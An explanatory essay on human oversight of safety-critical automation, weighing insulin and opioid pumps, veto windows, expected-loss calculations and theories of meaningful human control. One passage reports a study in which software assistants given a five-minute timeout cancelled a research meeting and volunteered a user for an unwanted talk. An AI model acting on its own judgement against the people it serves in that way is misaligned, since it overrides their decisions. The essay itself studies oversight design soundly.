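# Human Oversight and Automatic Response in Safety-Critical Systems

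## How a person can stand between a danger and the response

Human oversight of a safety-critical system means a person can approve, stop or correct what the system does. Automatic response means the system acts on a danger before anyone has approved the action. The two conflict when a danger develops faster than people can react. An implanted defibrillator shocks a heart within seconds of detecting a lethal rhythm. Some cars brake for a pedestrian the driver has not seen, some fighter jets pull up automatically to avoid hitting the ground, and nuclear reactors shut themselves down. Taking people out of the immediate response may save lives in such cases, but it may also leave them with a machine that nobody really controls.

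### A falling blood sugar, minute by minute

An insulin pump is an easier first example than a cockpit. A person with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes little or no insulin, sleeps wearing a pump that delivers insulin under the skin and a sensor that measures sugar there. Insulin lowers blood sugar, and too much of it can cause confusion, a seizure, unconsciousness and occasionally death. At three in the morning, the sleeper's blood sugar starts to fall. Either an alarm has to wake them, or the pump has to stop the insulin by itself. Trials have compared both kinds of pump, but the figures in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

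Suppose that, if nothing changes, blood sugar will reach a dangerous level 70 minutes after the first detectable sign that it is falling. Stopping the insulin pump takes 40 minutes to help, because insulin already under the skin goes on working, so the pump must stop within 30 minutes of that sign. This is the *time budget*, the time between the first detectable sign of danger and the moment when a response no longer helps. The budget depends on the remedy as well as the danger. Swallowing sugar works in 15 minutes, so a person who takes glucose tablets has a budget of 55 minutes.

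To respond to falling blood sugar, something must sense the change, interpret it, decide what to do and act. If a person makes the decision, they must also wake up.

| Step | Alarm, light sleep | Alarm, deep sleep | Pump stops by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense: the sensor takes a reading every five minutes | 5 min | 5 min | 5 min |
| Interpret: two more readings confirm the fall | 10 min | 10 min | 10 min |
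| Wake up | 2 min | 45 min | not needed |
| Decide | 3 min | 3 min | under a second |
| Act | 1 min | 1 min | under a second |
| Total (invented figures) | 21 min | 64 min | 15 min |

The alarm works well enough on the night of light sleep, with nine minutes to spare, but it fails on the night of deep sleep because by minute 64 even the sugar tablets come too late. If the sleeper woke after 20 minutes of alarm, at minute 39, stopping the pump would no longer help, but the tablets would.

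The *critical path* is the chain of steps that must finish before the response takes effect, so a delay in any step delays the response. In the alarm design, waking up is on the critical path. The automatic pump may sound the same alarm, and the sleeper may take the same 45 minutes to hear it, but the pump will have stopped the insulin long before then. A louder alarm would speed up the response in the alarm design but not in the automatic pump. A text message to a parent or an entry in the pump's log may be useful, but the response does not wait for either.

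With the sleeper off the path, the response still takes the remaining 15 minutes, all spent on sensing and interpreting. The designers could save five of them by acting on two readings instead of three, but this would cause more *false actions*, which are automatic responses that no danger warranted. Requiring a fourth reading would add five minutes and raise the chance of a *missed danger*, a real danger to which neither the system nor the person responded.

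### Four places for the person

A person can stand in one of four positions relative to the pump, and the same night comes out differently in each.

*In the loop* means that the system cannot act until a person approves each action. The pump displays a request to stop the insulin, sounds its alarm and waits. The sleeper approves the request at minute 21 if in light sleep and at minute 64 if in deep sleep. This arrangement protects against false actions. If the sleeper has only rolled onto the sensor and the pressure has caused a falsely low reading, they can wake, check and refuse.

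A *veto window* reverses the meaning of silence. The system announces an action and carries it out after a fixed delay unless a person stops it. Say the pump announces at minute 15 that it will stop the insulin at minute 25. The deep sleeper says nothing, and the insulin stops with five minutes left in the budget. The light sleeper needs six minutes to wake, think and press the button, so a veto is possible. The delay has to satisfy two conditions at once:

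time a person needs to object ≤ length of the window ≤ time left in the budget

In light sleep, any window between 6 and 15 minutes works. In deep sleep, the person needs 49 minutes but the budget is still only 15, so no window works. The person then can't use the veto in time, and it only delays the pump.

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who want limits on military robots, rejects this arrangement for a further reason in its *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*. It argues that a short time to veto reinforces *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. A sleeping person cannot veto at all, but someone who is wide awake and has ten seconds to object to a target may be no better a safeguard.

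*On the loop* means that the system acts at once while a person watches and can interrupt or override it. The pump stops at minute 15 and sounds the alarm. If the reading was false, the light sleeper restarts the insulin at minute 21 and the deep sleeper at minute 64. The deep sleeper has gone 49 minutes without insulin and wakes with somewhat raised blood sugar. That mistake is tolerable because a person can undo it. A defibrillator shock lasts a fraction of a second, so someone watching could hardly interrupt it, though they might prevent the next one. Whether a person is on the loop therefore depends on how long the system's action takes and how easily someone can reverse it, not just on whether it has an override button.

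*Out of the loop* means that the system acts and no person can intervene in time, though people set its limits beforehand and review what it did afterwards. The pump stops silently and starts again when the readings recover, or after two hours at the latest. The sleeper and a doctor chose the threshold and the two-hour limit at the clinic, and in the morning the sleeper can read what happened. This pump responds to falling sugar as fast as the on-the-loop pump does, and the sleeper sleeps better, but if the sensor is wrong, nobody finds out until morning.

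### Automation at one step and not at another

The division into sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting follows a model from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed it in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* as a basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. They called the stages information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. An older scale gave a whole system one of ten levels, from manual to fully automatic. In the four-stage model, each stage has its own level, so a machine can do nearly all of one stage and none of the next.

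Diabetes equipment shows why it matters which steps are automated. A glucose sensor with an alarm does all the measuring and most of the interpreting, but leaves the decision and the action to the wearer. With a plain insulin pump, the wearer pricks a finger, works out a dose and programs it, and the pump then delivers the insulin drop by drop through the night. Both devices could be described as half automatic, but they lack different abilities. The sensor can detect a dangerous glucose level but has no control over the insulin. The pump could stop the insulin within a second, but it doesn't measure glucose and so can't detect when stopping is necessary.

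The model describes a machine better than it predicts what the operator will do. In a reply to David Kaber, another human factors researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They were frustrated by the gap between what such models predict and what people see in real life, and wanted research to move out of constrained, artificial situations.

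Medical devices that use machine learning are concentrated in the early stages. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counted 1,614 authorizations on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list up to June 2026, 335 of them from 2025. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* (Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe, 2026) sorted the 1,357 entries on the list in January 2026 by main function. Interpreting images and signals accounted for 57.5%, and taking measurements for another 5.7%. Decision support, such as a risk score or an alert to a radiologist, made up 28.0%. Treatment planning and therapeutic support made up 7.7%, and even that group includes surgical planning software and dose calculators, which leave the action to a person.

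These categories do not correspond exactly to the four stages. Software that draws a ring around a suspected tumour has analysed an image, but one could say it has also made a decision. The far end of the scale is clearer. A team led by Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute grouped an earlier version of the list into 736 distinct devices. Carey's *New taxonomy clarifies function and data inputs of AI medical devices* reports that 84.1% of them help to assess a patient, for instance by diagnosis or monitoring, rather than to intervene. Surgical robots show the same pattern. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* (2026) puts 86% of those cleared by the FDA at the lowest level of autonomy, where the surgeon keeps complete control. Only 6% reach the level at which the robot carries out a task with the surgeon on the loop, watching and able to step in.

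Many of the medical machines that act alone are older and simpler. A pump that stops at a fixed threshold and a defibrillator that counts heartbeats need no machine learning. The FDA compiles its list mainly by searching its own records for AI terms, so the list can easily omit such devices and is a poor guide to how much of medicine already runs without a person's approval.

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a non-binding discussion paper about how to grade medical devices built on generative AI. According to a law firm's client alert, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the scheme has two axes: what the software does, and how bad the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. A consultancy's summary, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), lists four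 levels of activity: information that does not direct anyone, information that directs an action, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. Advice on adjusting a daily insulin dose ranks high even though it is only advice, and adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower the grade. Among systems that act autonomously, one that prescribes an antibiotic for a confirmed throat infection ranks below one that orders a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke.

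Neither axis measures time, so the grid accounts for the harm from a wrong action but not from a late one. That omission is odd given the last example. A clot-dissolving drug given in error can cause a fatal bleed, which is a good reason to want a doctor's approval, but a stroke goes on destroying brain tissue while the order waits for the doctor.

### What automation leaves for people to do

If the machine takes the steps it can do well, the person gets the rest. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of these leftover tasks. Its main examples are process plants, where automatic controls ran normal operation and a human operator was supposed to take over when something went wrong. Bainbridge pointed out that a designer who thinks people are unreliable still leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hard ones.

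A *handover* is the passing of control from machine to person, or back, while the system is running. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions. But manual skill fades without use, so an operator who has spent years watching a screen may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. Operators who ran a plant by hand used to come in a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone summoned by an alarm has no time for this. The machine has usually handed over control because something unusual is wrong, so an operator whose skill has faded must do a task that takes more skill than average.

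People do not monitor automatic systems well. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" for a person to check a computer's decisions as it makes them, when the plant installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and can process more variables.

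Good automation can also hide problems. A controller that corrects for a slow fault keeps the readings normal until it can correct no further. An insulin pump that cuts the supply every night could similarly hide the fact that the wearer's evening dose is too high. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

Bainbridge's paper still recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. For failures that unfold within a few seconds and without earlier warning, it calls a reliable automatic response necessary whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. When failures are slower, a person can gain time by using responses practised on a simulator until they are second nature. Stopping insulin for an hour is close to the first case, but an aircraft in flight cannot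 simply be shut down, because a person or an automatic system has to keep flying it.

The paper's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person, may need the greatest investment in training people. The paper is an argument based on other people's studies and examples from industry, and it tests nothing itself. Its logic also applies to someone who relies on an insulin pump overnight. Each night the pump handles is one less chance to practise managing low blood sugar by hand, which they will have to do when the pump breaks.

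### Outcomes and control are separate questions

Researchers can measure whether people come to less harm when a machine acts for them by counting seizures, deaths, crashes and needless shocks with and without the person on the critical path. Few have done this for the newest medical devices. The review *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) covered every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025 and found patient-outcome tests for only three. Its automated literature searches may have missed some studies, but they would have to have missed a great many to change the conclusion.

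A system can protect people without leaving them in control of it. For example, two pumps might both stop the insulin at minute 15. The wearer of the first chose its threshold with a doctor, knows what it will do, can switch off the automatic stop and reads the record afterwards. The maker of the second sets the threshold remotely, changes it without notice, keeps the record and never fitted an off switch. Both wearers wake up well, and a trial that counted hours of low blood sugar would find no difference between the pumps. Neither wearer approved the stop, but the first has a good deal of control over what happens at night and the second has almost none. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about which of these features control requires. The in-the-loop pump has the opposite problem. Its wearer has the final say over every stop, but on a night of deep sleep approves it at minute 64, too late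 to keep their blood sugar from reaching the dangerous level.

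## Calculating when waiting for a person costs more than it saves

A pump that stops the insulin at minute 15 clearly does better than a deep sleeper who approves the stop at minute 64. The comparison is harder with a light sleeper, who approves at minute 21, still within the time budget, and might have refused if the sensor was wrong. Choosing between a fast machine that makes needless stops and a slower person who prevents some of them requires measuring the harm from delay and the harm from needless stops on the same scale.

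Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a simple criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should respond to a failure. It weights the benefit or harm of each right or wrong decision by its probability, then assigns the job to whichever of the two has the better average result. The probabilities depend on how likely a failure is and how often the person and the machine each miss real failures or raise false alarms.

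The formula below uses similar inputs and adds a term for delay. That term is an addition made here, not a part of Sheridan and Parasuraman's criterion. For each responder, human or machine:

expected loss = p [m C + (1 − m) D(t)] + (1 − p) f F

Here p is the probability that the danger is real on a given occasion, m is the share of real dangers the responder misses, and C is the harm when nobody responds. D(t) is the harm that still occurs when the response comes after a delay of t. It grows with t until it equals C at the end of the time budget, when a response is no better than none. The last term covers occasions without danger, where f is the rate of false actions and F is the harm each one does.

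Call the part in square brackets H, the average harm when the danger is real. The machine should act alone when

p (H of person − H of machine) > (1 − p) (f of machine − f of person) F

The left side is what the machine saves in real emergencies, and the right side is what the person saves by refusing needless actions. If the person always responds too late, H of person equals C, however good their judgement is. They can still prevent needless actions, but they can't help in a real emergency.

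### One pump, two wards

Suppose a hospital pump gives a patient an opioid for pain after an operation. Too much of the drug can slow or stop a sleeping patient's breathing. A finger clip measures blood oxygen, and when the reading falls, the pump can either stop by itself, with nobody checking the patient until morning, or call a nurse, who looks at the patient and decides what to do. The figures that follow are hypothetical.

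The danger arises on 1 night in 100. The clip misses one real danger in ten, and the nurse misses the same ones because the nurse only comes when the clip sets off the alarm. A danger that gets no response causes 1,000 units of harm. Each minute of delay adds 50 units, so a response after 20 minutes is useless. The pump stops after 1 minute, while the nurse takes 6 on average. On a safe night, there is a 10% chance that a false reading stops the pump. The nurse recognizes four out of five false readings, which reduces the chance of a needless stop to 2% when the nurse decides. A needless stop causes 20 units of harm because the patient lies in pain until morning.

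For the pump, H is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 50 = 145, and the expected loss per night is 0.01 × 145 + 0.99 × 0.10 × 20 = 3.43. For the nurse, H is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 300 = 370, and the expected loss per night is 0.01 × 370 + 0.99 × 0.02 × 20 = 4.10. The pump should therefore act alone, even though more than half of its expected loss is unnecessary pain that it causes.

The answer doesn't survive much tampering. Each row below changes one figure and leaves the rest as they were.

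| Change | Pump acts alone | Nurse decides | Smaller loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.43 | 4.10 | Pump |
| Danger on 1 night in 200 | 2.72 | 2.25 | Nurse |
| Nurse takes 3 minutes | 3.43 | 2.75 | Nurse |
| A needless stop costs 40 | 5.41 | 4.49 | Nurse |

Waiting for a nurse and stopping the pump automatically break even if danger occurs on about 1 night in 140, if the nurse takes four and a half minutes to arrive, or if a needless stop costs 28. Two wards could therefore be right to set up the same pump differently because nurses are closer to the beds in one of them.

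The formula also assigns no cost to the nurse's time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes the cost of review in a model for AI systems that take many small actions. If errors don't spread, the policy with the lowest total cost is to review every action or none, depending on whether an unreviewed action does more harm on average than a review costs. If errors spread from one unreviewed action to the next, reviewing only some actions can cost the least. In one illustration, where the harm per action is a third of the review cost, the best policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. Those numbers come from the model's assumptions, so they can't be used to decide how many alarms a nurse should check.

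### Why most automatic actions can be false

Over 10,000 nights, the opioid pump meets 100 real dangers and stops for 90 of them. It also stops on 990 of the 9,900 safe nights. Only one stop in twelve is for a real danger. The general form is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of danger once the machine has acted:

probability that the danger is real = p (1 − m) / [p (1 − m) + (1 − p) f]

A better sensor helps less than one would expect when the danger is rare. Parasuraman and Hancock calculated this for collision warnings in cars, in a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999). Their hypothetical detector catches 99.23% of impending collisions and gives a false alarm in only 0.5% of safe situations. One alarm in six is true if one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, but this falls to one in 50 if only one situation in 10,000 is dangerous. If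 the designer then loosens the threshold to catch 99.9% of collisions, only one alarm in 286 is true.

Parasuraman and Hancock thought it clear that more than half of a system's alarms should be true if people are to attend to them, and cited evidence that mostly false alarms discourage people from responding and slow them down when they do. An automatic action doesn't depend on anyone believing the alarm. When the opioid pump gets a low reading, stopping has a one-in-twelve chance of preventing 950 units of harm and an eleven-in-twelve chance of causing 20. On average, that prevents about 79 units and causes about 18, so the pump should stop. A detector can therefore be too unreliable to work as an alarm and still be good enough to trigger an automatic action, provided a false action does little harm. Sudden braking on a motorway is more harmful than a pause in a drip, so it would be hard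 to justify a car that brakes needlessly fifty times for each real emergency.

### A second check that looks at the same evidence

Requiring a second opinion can reduce false actions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from one of them means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the same person and their evidence is independent, the chance rises to 83.1%.

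The jump depends on how independent the two opinions are. Amin and colleagues point out that if the AI reads the same X-ray as an expert, its opinion adds almost nothing to what the expert already knows. People tend to overlook this and take agreement as confirmation. In Amin and colleagues' mathematical model, this mistake can make a doctor with an AI do worse than a doctor alone. When their information overlaps heavily, the best arrangement in the model is for either the doctor or the AI to decide alone.

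The same problem affects missed dangers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) sets out the arithmetic for software security, where one AI model may write code and a related model may check it. The chance that a flaw gets past both is the product of their average failure rates plus a covariance, which is positive when both find the same cases hard. For example, suppose a finger clip slips off on one night in ten, and the pump misses every danger on those nights and none on the others. A nurse at a distant desk reads the same signal, so each misses 10% of dangers. If their failures were independent, 1% of dangers would get past both. Because they fail on the same nights, 10% do, and the nurse catches nothing that the pump misses.

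A nurse who walks to the bed and counts breaths has evidence separate from the clip's reading. The opioid example counted this benefit for false readings but not for missed dangers, because the nurse came only when the clip sounded an alert. Regular rounds would catch some of the dangers that the clip misses. Ghanem adds that people who see the machine's result before forming a view also lose independence, even if they have their own evidence.

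### When silence should count as consent

A veto window can give a lower expected loss than either automatic action or approval. Suppose a nurse is close by half the time and reaches the bed one minute after the alarm, and otherwise takes nine minutes. Including the minute the pump needs to detect the fall, the average delay is still six minutes. With a veto window, the pump announces that it will stop and waits one minute for an objection. Nurses who are close by prevent four out of five false stops, which reduces the overall rate of false stops from 10% to 6%, but every justified stop comes a minute later. The expected loss is 0.01 × 190 + 0.99 × 0.06 × 20 = 3.09, compared with 3.43 for the pump alone and 4.10 when the nurse must approve the stop.

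A nine-minute window would give every nurse time to object, but the loss would rise to 5.90, worse than either extreme. The short window works because most of the useful objections come early. After a minute of silence the nurse is probably far away, so waiting longer adds few useful objections.

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, proved more generally that a machine that has asked a person to decide should take the decision back once the expected harm from waiting any longer exceeds the advantage of the person's judgement over its own. If the harm grows at a steady rate and the person is equally likely to answer in any minute, the case for waiting does not weaken over time, so a machine that was right to ask should keep waiting. A time limit makes sense when the harm accelerates, or when an answer becomes less likely the longer the person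 stays silent.

Scerri and colleagues gave members of a research group software assistants that rearranged meetings and found speakers. At first, an assistant that had learned to leave a decision to its user waited indefinitely for an answer, while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant made the decision itself. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, and another volunteered its user for a talk the user didn't want to give. People at their desks answered in five minutes on average, but they took an hour on a handheld device and about two days to decide whether to give a talk.

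The replacement weighed the harm of waiting against the harm of a mistake, and it could also postpone a meeting to allow more time for an answer. The researchers report that it made sensible decisions over several months of daily use. An opioid pump could similarly allow more time for the nurse to respond by halving the dose while it waits.

Asking earlier also helps. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person who is available in any given period with probability a, and a task with x periods of other work that can be done in the meantime. If the agent asks at once, the expected finishing time is x + (1 − a)^x / a. For someone who is available one period in five, the expected wait is five periods when there is no other work. With five periods of other work, waiting adds only about 1.6 periods. On the ward, the pump should therefore call the nurse at the first suspicious reading instead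 of after the last confirming one, so that the nurse is already on the way while the pump takes the confirming readings, although this means the nurse will make more unnecessary trips.

For this pump, though, an immediate stop would be better than a veto window. The pump could stop and call the nurse, who restarts it if the reading was false. If a stop that the nurse corrects carries a loss of 5 instead of 20, the expected loss falls to 2.24. A veto window is better when the action is hard to undo and someone has time to object before harm occurs.

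When a fighter jet is about to hit the ground, there is very little time to respond. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes an automatic collision-avoidance system that first warns the pilot to pull up, and takes control only if the pilot doesn't respond. He classes this as a veto, with the warning giving the pilot time to use it. He also reports a computer simulation of an emergency procedure for a burst tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator. It compared giving the operator a veto, asking for approval, and acting first and informing the operator afterwards. The best arrangement depended on the measure. The veto had the shortest expected completion time, but acting first put the least mental load on the operator.

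### A take-off, second by second

Inagaki's main example shows that the best decision-maker can change within seconds. An aircraft is accelerating down the runway when a warning indicates that an engine has failed. The pilot should brake if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, and otherwise continue and take off on the remaining engines. Roughly, V1 is the highest speed at which the pilot can start braking and still stop on the runway, and the lowest from which the aircraft can safely take off without the failed engine.

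The rule is simple, but according to Inagaki the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the warning, work out what has happened, decide and begin to brake. According to statistics cited in his chapter in Scerbo and Mouloua's volume, crews reject about one take-off in 3,000, and about one rejected take-off in 1,000 ends with the aircraft running off the runway. In 58% of those accidents and incidents, the crew had rejected the take-off above V1.

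Inagaki built a probability model in which the warning may be false, the pilot needs time to react, and the pilot may misjudge the warning or fail to reach a judgement at all. He then compared the expected loss when the pilot decides with the loss when the computer does:

- If the warning comes far below V1, the pilot should decide. There is still time to brake, and a pilot may recognise a false warning that the computer would obey.
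- If it comes closer to V1, neither is always better. The answer depends on the details, such as how reliable the warning is and what each mistake costs.
- If it comes so close to V1 that neither pilot nor computer could start braking in time, the computer should decide, and its decision is to continue the take-off. The pilot's weakness here is that the engine failed *before* V1, which sounds like a reason to brake, although by the time anyone can brake it's too late.

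Inagaki called this arrangement *situation-adaptive autonomy*, in which the machine's authority rises and falls with the situation and the machine may at times act without an order. The boundaries in the model come from the pilot's reaction time, so a fixed rule such as "the pilot always has the final say" must be wrong in some of the seconds before V1.

Part of the problem may lie with the display. "Engine failure" means "stop" at one moment and "go" at the next, and the pilot has to work out which. In Inagaki's model, a display that gave the instruction itself, "go" or "abort", would let the pilot do as well as the computer in the last of the three cases, but the middle case would remain unsettled. In a later experiment, Inagaki, Takae and Moray found that a better display alone did not make people's decisions as accurate as they were when authority could pass to the computer.

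The same chapter reports an experiment with thirty students who ran a simulated heating plant in which pipes leaked or broke. They had far more accidents when the computer could only advise than when it could also shut the plant down by itself. The students did help prevent unnecessary shutdowns, and with small leaks and reliable warnings they lost less fluid than the automatic mode did. For severe faults, automatic action limited the loss better whether or not the warnings were reliable. Students in a simulation are not plant operators, but the results fit the formula's prediction that human review helps by preventing false actions and becomes less worthwhile as delay causes more harm.

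The experiment also led Inagaki to propose a level of automation that the usual ten-level scale lacked. At this level, the computer announces what it is about to do and does it, and the operator cannot veto the action. The announcement keeps the operator from being surprised, since there is no time to object.

### Five criteria in place of a calculation

Few designers have reliable figures for every term in the formula. Ghanem proposes five criteria for deciding how much autonomy to allow an action in software security:

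- **Consequence:** how much harm the action does if it's wrong.
- **Reversibility:** whether, and how fast, someone can undo it.
- **Time-criticality:** how the time available compares with the time a competent person needs for a review.
- **Verifiability:** whether there is a check on the action that doesn't share the machine's own blind spots.
- **Adversarial exposure:** whether an attacker can shape the information the machine acts on, or whether the action changes the machine's own data, thresholds or checks.

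The last of these has no counterpart in the formula, which assumes that dangers arise by chance and not because somebody wants to trigger a false action. In simplified form, the criteria lead to these assignments:

| Position of the person | When it applies | Ghanem's example |
|---|---|---|
| Out of the loop | Easy to undo, minor consequences, independent check, little exposure to attackers | Removing duplicate security alerts |
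| On the loop | Easy to undo or independently checked, with no time for review | Blocking a network address, with automatic expiry |
| In the loop | Severe or hard to undo, with time for an informed review | Merging code that controls who can log in |
| Person decides and acts, machine advises | No good independent check, and severe consequences or exposure to attackers | Interpreting odd behaviour in an industrial control system |

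People always decide on changes to the requirements and the limits within which a machine may act fast. Ghanem calls those limits an action envelope. A named person approves a class of actions in advance and is accountable for it. Ghanem leaves each organisation to define "severe" and "easy to undo".

Unlike the FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, this scheme takes time into account, but it works poorly for an implanted defibrillator. Nobody can undo a shock, a wrong one can do serious harm, and there is no time for a review. The scheme would let the device act only with a strong independent check on its reading of the heart. Without that check, the device cannot take an urgent action that falls outside the envelope. This caution is sensible for a network address, but it means a patient whose heart is in a lethal rhythm dies. The five criteria include the harm from a wrong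 action but do not separately include the harm from *not* acting, which is C in the formula and often the largest number in it. Ghanem says that cyber-physical systems, where computers control physical processes, need separate treatment because their actions often can't be reversed.

### Unknown, disputed and moving numbers

The probability of danger, p, is hard to measure because people respond to danger. Parasuraman and Hancock cite a simulation, based on 35,689 pairs of vehicles on a motorway in Albuquerque, that estimated 173 crashes for every million times the car in front stopped. At that rate, even if a detector caught 99.99% of dangers and had a false alarm rate of 0.01%, only about two in three of its alarms would be true. But a designer of automatic brakes needs to know how often a crash would follow if the driver did nothing, and that remained unknown because the drivers in the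 data were already braking and keeping their distance.

An error in the estimated probability of danger is less likely to change the decision when the person has no realistic chance of arriving in time than when they are only a little slow. On the ward where the nurse takes six minutes, the answer changes if the true probability is 30% lower than the hospital thinks. If the nurse takes more than 20 minutes, and so always arrives too late, the pump remains the better choice even if danger occurs on only 1 night in 535. The hospital could then overestimate the probability fivefold and still make the right decision.

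Organisations can measure some of the other terms. Experiments have measured how often supervisors overlook a failure, and device records show how long defibrillators take to shock, but figures from elsewhere may not fit a particular ward. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests recording how long people take to approve an action and how often they reject one. It also suggests inserting deliberately wrong proposals, with the resulting actions blocked, to see whether reviewers notice. For handovers, it suggests measuring what the machine does until the person is in competent control and how long that takes, which may be much longer than the time they take to press a button.

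Better measurement won't settle how much weight to give each harm. The example rated an unanswered emergency at 1,000 and a night of needless pain at 20, which makes one emergency as bad as fifty such nights. A patient who has been through one of those nights may disagree, and at a rating of 28 the answer changes. Adding up the harm also hides who suffers it. A needless stop and a missed danger both hurt the patient with the pump, but when a car brakes suddenly for a pedestrian, the person who gets hurt may be the driver behind. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. For example, a hospital might refuse any device that causes more than a certain number of needless stops, regardless of the total harm.

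Finally, the formula assumes that both responders face the same danger, but installing a machine can change the danger. Suppose doctors prescribe higher doses once the pump can stop by itself, and breathing problems double to 2 nights in 100. The pump's expected loss rises to 4.86, more than the 4.10 that patients faced when nurses decided and doses were lower. Unless the better pain relief makes up for it, the patients are worse off. A hospital that began measuring only after installing the pumps would still conclude that they were protecting its patients, because the expected loss with nurses deciding at the higher doses would be 7.79.

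## What human control means when nobody approves each action

Even if a hospital correctly calculates that its opioid pump should stop automatically, a patient could still ask who controls the pump. The answer depends on what "control" means, and people who write about the subject disagree. They disagree most clearly about devices that act too fast for anyone to approve their actions.

A hypothetical epilepsy implant reads electrical activity in the brain, detects the start of a seizure and sends a pulse within a second. The pulse usually stops the seizure, but it leaves the wearer unable to speak for half a minute, even if no seizure was coming. A lower detection threshold catches more seizures but causes more needless pulses. The wearer sings in a choir and minds the needless pulses more than most people would.

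### A phrase from the weapons debate

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. The campaign group Article 36 was using it by 2013. Opponents of these weapons feared that they would fail to tell civilians from soldiers and that nobody would be answerable for the mistakes. Some also thought it wrong to let a machine decide who dies, however well it did so. The phrase covered all these worries, which may be why so many governments and scholars could agree on it. But *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) pointed out that policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what it meant, so they didn't know what to require or build.

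Under the strictest definition, control requires a person who can approve or stop each action, so nobody controls the implant when it fires. Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell, two critics of autonomous weapons, insist that a human operator make a "near-time decision" to begin each attack. This standard is appealing because a person deciding at the time may notice circumstances that nobody foresaw when the rules were written.

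On a rival view, *control in advance*, choosing a threshold is a standing decision. Roorda, who also wrote about these weapons, argued that commanders keep control if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they deploy the weapon. They will then use it only where it behaves as they intend, and they are plainly at fault if they send it anywhere else. Similarly, the singer and a neurologist have already decided that the implant should fire whenever brain activity crosses a certain threshold. Ghanem's action envelope, which a named person approves beforehand, rests on the same idea, as does the ordinary thought that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result.

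The quality of a standing decision depends on how well the person making it understands what they are deciding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that following the procedure gives commanders that understanding. Before sending out an autonomous weapon, a general would have to judge its accuracy, the likely presence of civilians, whether the enemy could tamper with the software and whether staff could deactivate it in time, among other things. A neurologist with fifteen minutes for each patient may be in a similar position. Standing decisions can also become outdated. If the singer leaves the choir and nobody adjusts the implant, it will keep operating according to a preference the wearer no longer has.

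### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from an account by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza of when people are responsible for their own actions. On this account, the action must come from a mental process that responds to reasons, and the process must be the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia may see a stranger outside who needs help, know that they ought to go, and be unable to leave the house. Their own mind keeps them inside, but it isn't responding to the reasons they recognise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and turn the two requirements into conditions for controlling it.

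*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. A system passes this test if it would have behaved differently, in the right way, had the facts or people's reasons been different. The paper's example of a failure is an image classifier that detected snow instead of learning the difference between wolves and huskies. It seemed to tell them apart perfectly because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

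A good record therefore doesn't establish tracking. Suppose the implant's detector was trained on recordings of patients who clenched their jaws just before a seizure, and it detects the clenching instead of the seizure. It might work well for months and then fire when the singer bites into an apple.

*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody intends misuse, but no individual is in a position to both prevent the harm and answer for it. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*.

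A person can be responsible for harm without being in control when it happens. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but is responsible for it because of the earlier decision to drink before driving. Similarly, pilots normally defer to a collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. Their duty is to check beforehand that the system will let them do what they ought to do, and they depend on its designers to make that check possible.

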